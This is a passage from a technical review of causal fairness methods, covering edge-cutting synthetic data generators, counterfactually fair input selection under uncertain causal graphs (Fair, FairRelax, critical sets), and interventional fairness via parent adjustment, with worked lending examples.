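|---|---|---|
| North | 320 of 400 | 60 of 100 |
| South | 40 of 100 | 80 of 400 |

No two of the variables are independent, even given the third, so the equivalence class contains all six acyclic orientations of the triangle, one for each possible causal order of the variables. A belongs to Y's Markov boundary in all six, so the best predictor trained on these records would use religion whichever orientation is correct.

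Under Corollary 2, the generator first cuts the edge between A and Y. In the four orders where district (C) does not come last, this leaves a chain or a fork with C in the middle. Religion (A) then gives no information about Y beyond what district gives, so no further cut is needed. In the two orders where district comes last, the cut leaves the collider A → C ← Y, so the generator must also cut one of the two arrows into C.

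The results depend only on which variable comes last. If the outcome comes last, the generator gives the approval network the religion of a random applicant, so the approval rate in the north becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The other cases work the same way. The table shows the scores that the best model learns from each synthetic dataset, and the difference between the two faiths' average scores when the lender applies that model to its real applicants.

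| Last variable | Arrows cut | Score, north | Score, south | Gap among real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A → Y | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Religion | Y → A | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| District | the A–Y arrow and A → C | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| District | the A–Y arrow and Y → C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

None of these models uses religion, so each achieves unawareness, but the gap in scores ranges from zero to 0.31. The lender would also get a gap of 0.31 by deleting the religion column from its original records. The third row also illustrates the finding by Eitan and colleagues. Religion is independent of everything else in that synthetic dataset, so the dataset has no parity gap. The model still produces a gap of 0.19 among real applicants, because their religion and district are associated.

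Debiasing fails if the lender takes the list of cuts from one graph and the generator from another. Suppose the staff work out the cuts with the outcome last, which gives only the edge between A and Y, but the generator uses an order with district last. The generator then draws religion and approval independently, and draws district based on both. Among synthetic northerners, the approval rate is 61% for the majority faith and 79% for the minority. Most members of the majority live in the north whether or not their loans are approved, so a northern address is stronger evidence of approval for a member of the minority. A model trained on these data still uses religion, but now in favour of the minority.

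So the lender can pick any member of the class, but it must compute the cuts on the graph that the generator uses. In Kyono's *decaf-synthetic-data*, the published code for DECAF, the example script stores the graph in one variable and the list of edges to remove in another, so users should make sure the two match.

Conditional fairness raises the same problem if the lender treats district as the explanatory variable, because religion must be removed from the boundary in that case too. Nobody would normally choose an effect of the outcome as an explanatory variable, but someone might do so by accident when the graph leaves edges undirected.

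Demographic parity requires removing the same edges, A–Y and C–Y, in all six graphs. The synthetic outcome is then independent of everything, and every applicant gets a score of 0.5. The synthetic datasets still differ in where religious groups live. The share of the majority faith living in the north is 80% if the outcome comes last, 75% if religion does and 73% if district does. This difference doesn't affect the loan model, but it would matter to a researcher who used the released data to study where religious groups live.

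### What the DECAF experiments tested

The census results in the lender example come from comparing DECAF's synthetic data with and without cuts. A model trained on the original records, a US dataset called Adult, had a parity gap between the sexes of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.807. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.) A model trained on synthetic data with the cuts for demographic parity had a gap of 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.672. Most of the drop in AUROC came from the cuts rather than from generating the data.

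The causal graph for this experiment came from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the PC algorithm on the records after reducing each attribute to two values. They sorted the attributes into three tiers by time. Sex, age, race and native country came first, education and marital status second, and everything else, including income, third. They also assumed that nothing causes sex. This background knowledge fixes the direction of every edge between tiers, including every edge from sex to a later attribute. The Adult results therefore show that the cuts can work when the most important edge directions are already known, but provide little evidence about graphs whose edge directions are uncertain.

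Van Breugel and colleagues addressed that doubt with a separate test on credit-approval records with bias injected at a level of 0.8. They reversed edges in the graph and repeated the experiment ten times. The test measured fairness only by criteria that don't depend on edge direction. Good results from a generator with reversed edges would support using a partly wrong graph for unawareness or demographic parity. They would not show that direction is irrelevant in general, because indirect and proxy discrimination could change completely while both measures stayed the same. In the religion, district and income example, reversing one edge creates or destroys the path through district without changing any observed rate.

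Reversing a random edge is also a poor test of the claim about equivalence classes. Reversing X → W keeps a DAG in its class only if the other parents of W are exactly the parents of X. Any other reversal that creates no cycle changes the implied independences, so the generator may fail for reasons unrelated to Markov equivalence.

The evidence from DECAF is also somewhat shaky. *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* reproduced most of the accuracy results on Adult. The fairness results generally followed the original pattern, but the numbers were not comparable. The replication failed to reproduce the experiment in which van Breugel and colleagues injected bias and then removed it. The replicators had to rewrite or add large sections of code and changed the set-up considerably, so DECAF may not be the cause of the failure.

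### Ten generators, with and without arrows

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock provide much broader evidence in *Portable Causal Fairness*. They implemented the three sets of cuts in ten generators and completed 2,640 runs on Adult and on COMPAS, US criminal justice records whose outcome is reoffending within two years. Seven generators follow a directed graph: four adversarial networks including DECAF, two diffusion models, and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. The other three build an undirected graph from noisy counts of pairs of columns. The authors prevent these three from measuring any pair that would complete a forbidden path.

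In each run they trained a classifier on the synthetic data and measured its parity gap on real people. They compared each run with an otherwise identical one without cuts. The table gives the results for demographic parity, except where the uncut data were too poor to train a useful classifier.

| Generators | Adult: gap | Adult: AUROC | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graph | 0.210 → 0.103 | 0.794 → 0.640 | 0.234 → 0.168 | 0.662 → 0.626 |
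| Adversarial networks | 0.164 → 0.018 | 0.770 → 0.535 | 0.254 → 0.160 | 0.653 → 0.554 |
| Diffusion models | 0.159 → 0.025 | 0.805 → 0.493 | 0.218 → 0.137 | 0.647 → 0.515 |
| TabPFN | 0.200 → 0.056 | 0.846 → 0.489 | 0.338 → 0.104 | 0.693 → 0.536 |

The gap shrinks in every family, including the one without arrows, as expected if demographic parity does not depend on edge direction. Golob and colleagues call the directed graph in DECAF "a design choice". Under conditional fairness, removing an edge reduced the gap by about the same amount in both graph types, but it lowered AUROC about two and a half times as much in directed graphs. Golob and colleagues explain the difference by saying that an undirected generator leaves out the pair before it fits the data, whereas a directed one must run a trained network on unfamiliar inputs.

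But the smallest gaps occur with classifiers that have learned almost nothing. On Adult, the AUROC after the cuts is close to 0.5 in all three directed families. A classifier that guesses treats both groups alike, so part of the reduction may be a side effect of lost accuracy. In a larger study of 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues scrambled the labels until the classifier lost as much AUROC as it had from the cuts. For TabPFN, this noise alone achieved 98% of the gap reduction from the demographic parity cuts and 82% of that from the conditional fairness cuts. The figures for diffusion were 96% and 75%. This evidence supports cutting edges more strongly for conditional fairness, since more of its effect remains after allowing for lost accuracy. Its cuts also reduced AUROC less on average, by about 0.08 compared with 0.16 for demographic parity.

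A causal graph may not be necessary if the only goal is equal rates of positive predictions. Golob and colleagues compared cutting edges in one undirected generator with eight standard methods that adjust the released data, the classifier or its predictions. At the looser of two privacy settings, the demographic parity cuts left a gap of 0.006 on Adult, while a method that adjusts the predictions afterwards to equalise error rates left a gap of 0.015. On COMPAS, the same method did much better than the cuts, with a gap of 0.023 against 0.148. None of the methods was much more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, so this comparison is little help in judging the trade-off with accuracy. Cutting edges has the practical advantage that a publisher can build the repair into the data, whereas later users can leave out a correction to the model.

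Golob and colleagues specified the directed graphs by hand and kept each one fixed across generators, so the study does not show what would happen with a different member of the equivalence class. Their version of unawareness cuts only the direct edge, so it would leave the collider in place in the triangle with district last. Their main measure, a parity gap, has the same value in every graph that fits the data, so it cannot be used to tell whether the cuts removed the paths that a path-based criterion would forbid.

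## Choosing predictors that are fair in every possible graph

Kusner and colleagues proved that a model is counterfactually fair if all its inputs are non-descendants of A, because changing A does not change those inputs.

The undirected edges of an MPDAG can leave it unclear which variables those are, so Zuo and colleagues sort the variables other than A into three types:

- A definite descendant of A is a descendant in every DAG that the MPDAG allows.
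- A definite non-descendant is a descendant in none of them.
- A possible descendant is a descendant in some of them but not all.

A model that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever of the remaining DAGs is the true one.

### A six-variable example

Suppose the bank that worries about marital status has also recorded each customer's occupation, income, home ownership, savings and inheritance. It wants to predict repayment, which comes after all of these, so we can leave the outcome out of the graph. The CPDAG has a row of undirected edges and three arrows:

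- occupation – income – marital status – home ownership
- income → savings, home ownership → savings, inheritance → savings

The arrows into savings have fixed directions because they form unshielded colliders. Directing the undirected edges must not create new unshielded colliders, so no two arrows in the row can point at the same variable. This leaves four DAGs, one for each variable that the arrows could start from.

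| Arrows start from | Directions along the row | Descendants of marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | occupation → income → marital status → home | home, savings |
| Income | occupation ← income → marital status → home | home, savings |
| Marital status | occupation ← income ← marital status → home | income, occupation, home, savings |
| Home ownership | occupation ← income ← marital status ← home | income, occupation, savings |

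Savings appears in all four lists, so it is a definite descendant, even though the CPDAG has no directed path from marital status to savings. Inheritance appears in none, so it is a definite non-descendant. Income, occupation and home ownership are possible descendants.

### The critical set

Listing every DAG soon becomes impractical. A graph with an undirected edge between every pair of ten variables has 10! = 3,628,800 DAGs in its class. Zuo and colleagues therefore work out each variable's type from the MPDAG itself.

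The starting point is a result by Perković and colleagues that a variable T is a definite non-descendant of A if and only if no possibly causal path runs from A to T. Every path from marital status to inheritance ends with the edge between savings and inheritance, which points from inheritance to savings. None of these paths can be causal, so inheritance is a definite non-descendant of marital status.

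Zuo and colleagues use the critical set of A with respect to T to separate definite from possible descendants. This set contains every neighbour of A that lies on a chordless possibly causal path from A to T. A path is chordless if no edge joins two of its non-consecutive variables.

If the first edge of such a path points away from A, all the later edges must point towards T, because otherwise the path would contain a new unshielded collider. So in any given DAG, T is a descendant of A exactly when A has an arrow to at least one member of the critical set.

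Two members can't both point into A if no edge joins them, because A would then become a new unshielded collider. If edges join every pair of members, and the MPDAG has no arrow from A to any of them, Zuo and colleagues prove that some DAG in the class has all of them pointing into A. This gives their Theorem 4.5, which states that T is a definite descendant of A if and only if one of these conditions holds:

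- The MPDAG contains an arrow from A to a member of the critical set.
- The critical set contains two variables that no edge joins.

If the critical set is empty, T is a definite non-descendant. Otherwise, T is a possible descendant. For the bank, this gives the same answers as listing the four DAGs:

| Variable | Critical set | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | income and home ownership, with no edge between them | definite descendant |
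| Occupation | income | possible descendant |
| Income | income | possible descendant |
| Home ownership | home ownership | possible descendant |
| Inheritance | empty | definite non-descendant |

If an edge also joined income and home ownership, both could point into marital status at once, and savings would be only a possible descendant.

Checking that a path is chordless requires looking for edges between all pairs of non-consecutive variables on it. Zuo and colleagues prove that a simpler search finds the same critical set. The search starts from each child of A and each variable that an undirected edge joins to A, then extends paths one step at a time. For each path it stores only the starting neighbour and the last two variables. It never moves to another neighbour of A, and it follows an undirected edge only if no edge joins the new variable to the one two steps before it. When a path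 reaches T, the search adds the starting neighbour to the critical set and drops all other paths from that neighbour.

Because the search processes each stored triple at most once, its worst-case cost for one target is

$$O\big((|sib(A)| + |ch(A)|) \cdot |E|\big)$$

where sib(A) is the set of variables that undirected edges join to A, ch(A) is the set of A's children, and |E| is the number of edges. Classifying every variable multiplies this by the number of variables. For the ten-variable graph with 3,628,800 DAGs, the product is 9 × 45 × 10 = 4,050.

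### Fair and FairRelax

Zuo and colleagues propose two rules for choosing inputs. The rule they call Fair uses only definite non-descendants. FairRelax also uses possible descendants, which usually makes predictions more accurate but may make them unfair.

Fair may leave too few inputs for a useful model. The bank could use only inheritance, although income and occupation would also be safe if the true graph starts from occupation. Too few inputs can remain even when the whole graph is known. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex influenced both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, so they had no observed variable to use.

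FairRelax would let the bank use income, occupation, home ownership and inheritance. Any one of the first three might be a non-descendant of marital status, but they cannot all be, because marital status affects income, home ownership or both in each of the four DAGs. The model would therefore use a descendant of marital status whichever DAG is correct. The same happens whenever A has undirected edges to two variables that have no edge between them.

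Learning the direction of another edge can help, even if that edge doesn't touch A. If the bank learns that occupation affects income, Meek's rule 1 orients the rest of the row and leaves only the first DAG. Income and occupation become definite non-descendants of A, so Fair can use them. Home ownership becomes a definite descendant, so FairRelax has to drop it.

### When nothing causes the sensitive attribute

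If no measured variable causes A (the root assumption), the two rules choose the same inputs, because there are then no possible descendants (Zuo and colleagues, Proposition 5.2).

If T is a possible descendant of A, a possibly causal path runs from A to T, and we can shorten it until no edge joins two variables that are two steps apart on it. The first edge must point away from A, because nothing causes A. By Meek's rule 1, the second edge must then point towards T, and so must every later edge. The MPDAG therefore contains a directed path from A to T, so T is a definite descendant.

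The definite non-descendants are then exactly the non-descendants in the true DAG, so the analyst can choose inputs as well as someone who knows the whole graph. The analyst can identify them by following the arrows from A, even if many edges elsewhere remain undirected. The result still requires the MPDAG to be correct, and it may leave few inputs. In the bank's case, the assumption leaves only the third DAG, in which inheritance is the only non-descendant.

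Zuo and colleagues justify the assumption partly by citing Kusner and colleagues' advice to treat causes of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too. But *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) describes this advice as "never a fundamental property" of counterfactual fairness, because deciding which attributes deserve protection is a value judgement. The assumption is also more plausible for sex than for marital status, which income may well affect.

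### Simulations with correct and learned graphs

Zuo and colleagues tested both rules on random DAGs with 10, 20, 30 or 40 variables and twice as many edges, using 100 DAGs of each size. For each DAG, they picked a sensitive attribute and an outcome at random and generated 1,000 records from linear equations. They then changed each person's sensitive attribute, kept the noise the same, and recalculated the other variables. They measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between a person's predictions before and after the change.

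Zuo and colleagues compared Fair and FairRelax with three other models. Full uses every attribute, Unaware drops only A, and Oracle uses the non-descendants of A in the true DAG. In the main test, they derived the CPDAG from the true DAG and added some of the true edge directions as background knowledge. In a robustness test, they learned the CPDAG from the data with GES. The table gives the results for 10 variables. RMSE (root mean squared error) measures the typical size of a prediction error.

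| | Full | Unaware | FairRelax | Oracle | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness, correct CPDAG | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfairness, learned CPDAG | 0.264 | 0.203 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.079 |
| RMSE, correct CPDAG | 0.621 | 0.637 | 1.031 | 1.065 | 1.137 |
| RMSE, learned CPDAG | 0.616 | 0.631 | 1.071 | 1.079 | 1.112 |

With the correct CPDAG, Fair's score of zero follows from the theory, so only the errors are informative. Excluding descendants raises the RMSE by 0.444 from Full to Oracle, and not knowing all the edge directions raises it by another 0.072 from Oracle to Fair. With 30 variables, these increases are 0.252 and 0.175, so missing directions can account for a large part of the total. But in a version with nonlinear equations and 10 variables, Fair's RMSE was less than 2% above Full's.

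The results also varied a lot around the averages. In about ten of the 100 graphs, nearly every attribute was a descendant of A, which produced extreme values for both unfairness and error.

FairRelax became fairer as Zuo and colleagues revealed more edge directions, but the improvement varied with the number of variables. When they increased the share of undirected edges whose directions they revealed from 10% to 60%, unfairness fell from 0.075 to 0.018 with 10 variables, but only from 0.080 to 0.056 with 30.

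Zuo and colleagues conclude from the robustness test that FairRelax performs much the same with a learned CPDAG. This seems too generous, because FairRelax's unfairness more than tripled, from 0.023 to 0.084. Fair lost its guarantee and was about two-fifths as unfair as simply dropping A.

*Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (Zheng, Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with learned graphs and data grouped into discrete values. With 30 variables, Fair and FairRelax had average unfairness of 0.053 and 0.055, slightly worse than Unaware's 0.044. The results varied so much between graphs that the difference may be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect the rules to work reliably when the graph contains errors.

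### Testing only the neighbourhood of A

Zheng and colleagues try to reduce these errors by learning only the part of the graph around A. They classify each variable T with a few independence tests, where pa(A) stands for the parents of A in the MPDAG:

- If A and T are independent given pa(A), then T is a definite non-descendant.
- If A and T are dependent given pa(A) and sib(A) together, then T is a definite descendant.
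- T is also a definite descendant if A and T are dependent given pa(A) and Q, for every maximal clique Q in sib(A). A maximal clique is a group in which edges join every pair and which no other member of sib(A) could join.
- In all other cases, T is a possible descendant.

In the bank's CPDAG, marital status has no parents, and income and home ownership each form a clique of one. Inheritance is unconditionally independent of marital status, so it is a definite non-descendant. Savings depends on marital status given income alone, because of the path through home ownership, and given home ownership alone, because of the path through income, so it is a definite descendant. Occupation becomes independent of marital status given income, so it is only a possible descendant.

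Fang and colleagues introduced tests of this kind for CPDAGs in 2022. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (2025) uses them to classify the relation between two chosen variables in both directions.

In Zheng and colleagues' simulations with 10 variables, the local version of Fair reduced unfairness to 0.012, from 0.058 for the original. But its RMSE was 0.590, compared with 0.518 for the original and 0.513 for Oracle. It probably also excluded safe variables, so some of the improvement in fairness may come from using fewer inputs.

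They also applied both methods to records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. The local method classified job, the month of the last contact, the number of contacts in the campaign and the number of days since an earlier campaign as definite descendants. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, using a learned MPDAG, classified all four as definite non-descendants. Zheng and colleagues argue that marital status plausibly affects a person's job, but an effect on the month of the bank's last call seems less plausible.

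Neither method found any possible descendants in these data, so an analyst using only one of them would have seen no sign of uncertainty. Possible descendants reflect differences between DAGs in the estimated class, but do not show whether the class itself is wrong.

### The student data

Zuo and colleagues' real-data test predicts the average mathematics grade of 395 students from records with 32 attributes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They learned a CPDAG with GES, added the background knowledge that age affects both school and extra educational support, and applied the root assumption to sex. In the resulting MPDAG, sex has four definite descendants: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Every other attribute is a definite non-descendant, so Fair and FairRelax give the same model.

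| | Full | Unaware | Fair and FairRelax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | 0.761 | 0.250 | 0 |
| RMSE | 3.490 | 3.482 | 3.509 |

The fair model dropped four attributes, yet its error here was only 0.019 higher, which is tiny compared with the standard deviations of about 0.3 between runs.

The zero for unfairness is much weaker evidence. Nobody knows what these students' records would have been if their sex had been different, so Zuo and colleagues had to simulate them. They drew a DAG at random from those their MPDAG allows, fitted linear equations to the real data, and changed each student's sex while keeping that student's noise terms. The inputs to Fair are non-descendants of sex in every such DAG, so the simulated unfairness had to be zero. The choice of DAG also made no difference, because the undirected edges were irrelevant to the effects of sex. If sex does affect an attribute that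 GES classified as a non-descendant, such as absences, this test could not detect it.

### Using descendants whose influence cancels

A model that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. A model that uses descendants of A can also be fair if A's influence on the prediction cancels out, as in the insurer's regression on car colour and race. Similarly, if a test score is $X = \alpha A + U$, where U is the student's ability, the prediction $\hat{Y} = X - \alpha A$ equals U and is counterfactually fair.

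This method can recover useful information. For the law students, Kusner and colleagues estimated the parts of the exam scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not explain, and used those parts as inputs. Their model's RMSE was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables.

Zuo and colleagues accept that cancellation is possible, but reply that it depends on structural equations that no one can confirm from data, even data from interventions on every variable. In the test score example, suppose A is 0 or 1, and U follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The equation $X = \alpha A + (1-2A)U$ then gives each group the same distribution of scores as the original equation does, and the same results if someone intervenes on A. For a student with A = 0 and a score of 2, U is 2 under both equations. Setting A to 1 leaves the prediction at 2 under the original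 equation, but under the other the score becomes α − 2 and the prediction falls to −2.

An undirected edge between A and X makes the problem worse, because a correction that removes unfairness in one graph adds it in another. If X affects A, the score itself is a fair input, but the "corrected" prediction $X - \alpha A$ is unfair because changing A doesn't change X and shifts the prediction by α. Zuo and colleagues suggest future work could look for cancellations across an MPDAG, but they note that each DAG has its own background factors and that going through all the DAGs is unrealistic.

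*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) avoids discarding descendants by combining two predictions, one from a person's actual attributes and one from their counterfactual attributes. The method also needs the strong assumption about the equations that a person's actual attributes exactly determine their counterfactual ones.

In a later paper, Zuo and colleagues keep descendants and penalise the remaining effect of A. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also work with a partly known graph in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*. Both papers aim at interventional fairness instead.

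### Recent extensions

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, extend the approach to models that use every variable. They classify variables with the same kind of local tests, then calculate how far a prediction could change if different subsets of the possible descendants were real descendants. They then adjust the model's outputs to keep the worst case below a tolerance of 0.05.

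If k of the features describing a person are possible descendants, the method considers up to $2^k$ subsets of them, some of which may not correspond to any DAG in the equivalence class. In the bank example, three possible descendants give eight subsets, but the four DAGs produce only three of these: home ownership alone, income with occupation, and all three features. The bounds can therefore be wider than they need to be to cover every DAG in the class.

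In simulations with 20 variables and graphs learned by PC, Su and colleagues report that the new method had an unfairness of 0.044 and an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 0.057 and 79.5% for Fair. On the Adult census records, the new method had an unfairness of 0.043 and an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 0.097 and 70.4% for Fair.

The Adult comparison needs some caution. Su and colleagues had no true graph for these data, so they measured unfairness using a DAG drawn at random from a learned CPDAG, after deleting any arrows into the sensitive attribute. Fair uses only variables that are non-descendants of the sensitive attribute in every DAG of the class, so its score should have been zero if it had used the same graph. Its score of 0.097 suggests that it used a different one.

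When there are too many variables to learn a reliable CPDAG, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) proposes grouping them into clusters and learning a graph over the clusters, which takes far fewer independence tests. The method aims for interventional fairness and penalises the worst case over the sensitive attribute's possible parent sets.

Theorem 4.5 does not apply directly to such graphs, because it relies on the rule that two variables can't both point into A if no edge joins them. Two clusters with no edge between them can sometimes both point into the sensitive cluster, since each may affect a different variable in it. Chikahara therefore uses extra marks on the graph, which record the results of independence tests on each triple of clusters, to decide which clusters can be parents together.

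## Limiting the effect of a sensitive attribute when its causes are uncertain

Restricting a model to non-descendants of A can leave it with very few inputs. The alternative is to let the model use every variable, including A, and train it so that intervening on A barely changes the distribution of its predictions. This goal, called interventional fairness, is weaker than counterfactual fairness because individual predictions may change as long as the changes balance out over the population, but it does not require the structural equations.

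Lenders cannot intervene on an applicant's religion, so they have to calculate $P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a))$ from observational data. The result depends on only a small part of the causal graph.

### Adjusting for the parents of A

Intervening on A removes A's own factor, $P(a \mid pa)$, from the factorisation of the joint distribution. Here pa stands for the values of A's parents. For any combination of values v in which A equals a, this gives

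$$P(v \mid do(a)) = \frac{P(v)}{P(a \mid pa)}$$

Summing over every variable except Y and the parents of A gives

$$P(y, pa \mid do(a)) = \frac{P(y, a, pa)}{P(a \mid pa)} = P(y \mid a, pa)\,P(pa)$$

and summing over the parents as well gives the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_{pa} P(y \mid a, pa)\,P(pa)$$

The exception is when Y is a parent of A. Intervening on A then has no effect on Y, so the interventional distribution of Y is P(y).

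The formula depends on the graph only through A's parents. So if two DAGs in a class give A the same parents, they also give A the same total effect, even if they orient all the other undirected edges differently.

Adjusting for the wrong variables can hide an effect completely. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) gives an example in which a variable A has no parents. Raising A by one unit raises each of two other variables by 0.8, and a one-unit rise in either of those raises the outcome by one unit. A regression of the outcome on all three variables gives A a coefficient of zero. A regression on A alone gives the correct total effect, 1.6, because A has no parents to adjust for.

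### IDA: one effect for each possible set of parents

Maathuis and colleagues wanted to know which genes affect the production of riboflavin (vitamin B2) in a bacterium, so that biologists could test the most promising ones first. They had only observational data and no known graph. Their method, IDA, computes the effect under every possible set of parents:

1. Estimate the CPDAG.
2. List the subsets S of the variables that undirected edges join to A. Keep S if pointing its members into A, and all the other undirected edges out of A, creates no new unshielded collider at A.
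3. For each S that remains, adjust for S together with A's definite parents. With Gaussian data, this means regressing Y on A and those variables and reading off A's coefficient.

In the lender's CPDAG, religion – district – approval, religion's only undirected edge connects it to district, so religion has two possible parent sets. Its effect on approval is 0.24 if it has no parents, as in the chain, and 0 if district is its parent, as in the fork.

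The fork and the reversed chain share the second parent set, so computing the effect in all three DAGs would give 0.24, 0 and 0. The shortcut does not record how many times each value occurs, but *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) notes that the distinct values are enough for bounds. The smallest absolute value, here zero, is a lower bound on the size of the effect. An auditor who wants to rule out a large effect would look at the largest absolute value instead.

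In the bank's graph, undirected edges join marital status to income and to home ownership. Marital status could have no parents, income alone, or home ownership alone. It can't have both as parents because no edge joins income and home ownership. The four DAGs therefore require only three calculations, one for each possible set of parents.

Listing A's possible parent sets instead of every DAG saves more work as the class grows. If k undirected edges meet A in a CPDAG and the neighbours they connect to A are all adjacent to one another, any subset of them can be parents of A, which gives $2^k$ possible parent sets. If no two of those neighbours are adjacent, there are only k + 1. In the ten-variable graph with 3,628,800 DAGs, A has 512 possible parent sets.

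### If nothing causes A, the goal is demographic parity

Under the root assumption, A has no parents and the adjustment formula reduces to

$$P(\hat{y} \mid do(a)) = P(\hat{y} \mid a)$$

Under the root assumption, interventional fairness with no admissible variables requires $P(\hat{y} \mid a) = P(\hat{y} \mid a')$, which is demographic parity. The other edge directions do not matter in this case, so an analyst can skip causal discovery and use any standard method for equalising predictions between groups.

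This equivalence does not extend to counterfactual fairness. If test scores actually follow the alternative equation, $X = \alpha A + (1-2A)U$, the corrected score $X - \alpha A$ satisfies demographic parity and interventional fairness but not counterfactual fairness.

With admissible variables, edge directions can matter again. Take the earlier example of a lender that decides by income, where religion affects both district and income and the edge between those two is undirected. If district is admissible, the lender has to compare incomes between faiths with district held fixed by intervention:

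- If district affects income, the distribution of income under the intervention is P(income | religion, district).
- If income affects district, fixing the district has no effect on income, and the distribution is P(income | religion).

The same model can pass in one case and fail in the other. Intervening on several variables also makes parent adjustment harder, because a parent of an admissible variable may be an effect of A. Adjusting for that parent would then remove part of the effect being estimated. Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson (2014) extended IDA to simultaneous interventions in *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data*.

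### Adding the prediction to the graph

Causal discovery uses data on A and the other attributes, but the prediction Ŷ doesn't exist until someone trains a model. Zuo and colleagues (2024) therefore learn an MPDAG without Ŷ and then add Ŷ as a child of every variable, since the model may use all of them.

They prove that the enlarged graph is still an MPDAG. Adding Ŷ orients only edges that end at Ŷ, because no arrow leaves Ŷ. When one of Meek's rules involves a variable with no outgoing arrows, the edge it orients always touches that variable. If the new arrows had triggered Meek's rules and oriented edges elsewhere, the original graph would have been missing information.

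A theorem from Perković (2019), *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, applies to the enlarged graph. It extends the condition from the loan example to a set of variables S. The effect of S on an outcome is identifiable from an MPDAG if and only if no possibly causal path from S to the outcome starts with an undirected edge, counting only paths whose sole member of S is the first node. Earlier adjustment criteria were sufficient but not necessary for identifiability.

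The theorem also gives a formula for the effect. Variables that undirected edges connect go into one group, or "bucket", and the formula treats each bucket as a single unit. In the example with religion, district and income, the last two form a bucket and

$$P(\text{district}, \text{income} \mid do(\text{religion})) = P(\text{district}, \text{income} \mid \text{religion})$$

The lender can calculate this without knowing which of the two affects the other.

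The condition is simpler for a prediction Ŷ because every variable V has an arrow into Ŷ, so any undirected edge A – V starts a possibly causal path A – V → Ŷ. The effect needed for interventional fairness is therefore identifiable if and only if no undirected edge connects A or an admissible variable to a variable that is neither. An undirected edge between A and an admissible variable does not prevent identification.

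If every attribute other than A is admissible, the group contains all the attributes and the effect is always identifiable. The criterion then requires only that changing A, with all other inputs fixed, does not change the prediction.

If there are no admissible variables, the condition is that no undirected edge touches A. Zuo and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when A has no possible descendants. In such graphs, their 2022 rules for selecting inputs already identify which variables are safe. The newer method adds accuracy there because it can use descendants of A, but it doesn't add a way to deal with uncertainty about A's causes.

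### Training with a penalty

Zuo and colleagues train a neural network to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between } P(\hat{Y} \mid do(a)) \text{ and } P(\hat{Y} \mid do(a'))$$

with admissible variables fixed on both sides. A larger λ gives more weight to fairness. They measure the difference by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. To calculate it, they fit a distribution to each bucket given its parents, generate artificial records for each value of A, and run the model on those records.

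They tested the method on random graphs with 5 to 30 variables, using 10 graphs of each size and 1,000 records per graph. A model restricted to definite non-descendants had almost no unfairness but much larger errors than a model that used all the inputs. For some values of λ, the penalised model was nearly as fair as the restricted model, and its errors were close to those of the model with all the inputs. In these main tests, they supplied any edge directions needed to identify the effect.

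The experiments also used two real datasets: the student data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, with age as the sensitive attribute. Only the 4,539 borrowers who were 23 or 30 years old were kept. Every other attribute in the borrower data was a descendant of age, so selecting non-descendants would have left no inputs. The penalised model could still reduce unfairness, at some loss of accuracy.

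The experiments on both datasets assume that nothing causes the sensitive attribute and include no admissible variables. Interventional fairness is then the same as demographic parity, and the "interventional" test data are the real test records split by sex or by age. The two experiments are therefore evidence that the penalty can reduce a parity gap, a task that needs no graph, but they do not test the method on uncertain edges. The student test set also had only 19 records for one sex and 20 for the other.

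When the effect is not identifiable, Zuo and colleagues list the MPDAGs that result from each valid orientation of the problematic edges and penalise the average unfairness over them. They tested this on four random graphs, which had 2, 4, 2 and 9 such MPDAGs. At the same level of unfairness, the predictions were not necessarily worse than those of a model trained on the true MPDAG, although Zuo and colleagues note that the two models penalised different things.

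### Average or worst case

Unfairness cannot be negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero in every graph. The choice between the average and the worst case matters when the lender accepts some unfairness to gain accuracy.

Li and colleagues penalise the worst case. They list the possible parent sets of A as IDA does, and add a check from Fang and He for graphs that include background knowledge. A neighbour that becomes a child of A must not have an arrow into a neighbour that becomes a parent, because that arrow would close a loop. For each parent set, they train a model of the probability of A given those parents, and weight each person by the inverse of the probability of their actual value of A.

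In the loan example, if district is the parent of religion, the 400 northerners of the majority faith each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the 100 southerners of that faith each get 1/0.2 = 5. Both groups then count as 500 people, so the weighted majority is half northern, as is the weighted minority. If religion has no parents, everyone gets a weight of 2 and the original difference remains. The method alternates between re-estimating these effects and updating the predictor to reduce the largest one.

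The loan example also shows a possible downside of this protection. Here the model can use both religion and district, and the effect of religion is measured by the difference in average scores. The table compares three models.

| Model | Majority: north, south | Minority: north, south | Effect if religion affects district | Effect if district affects religion | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
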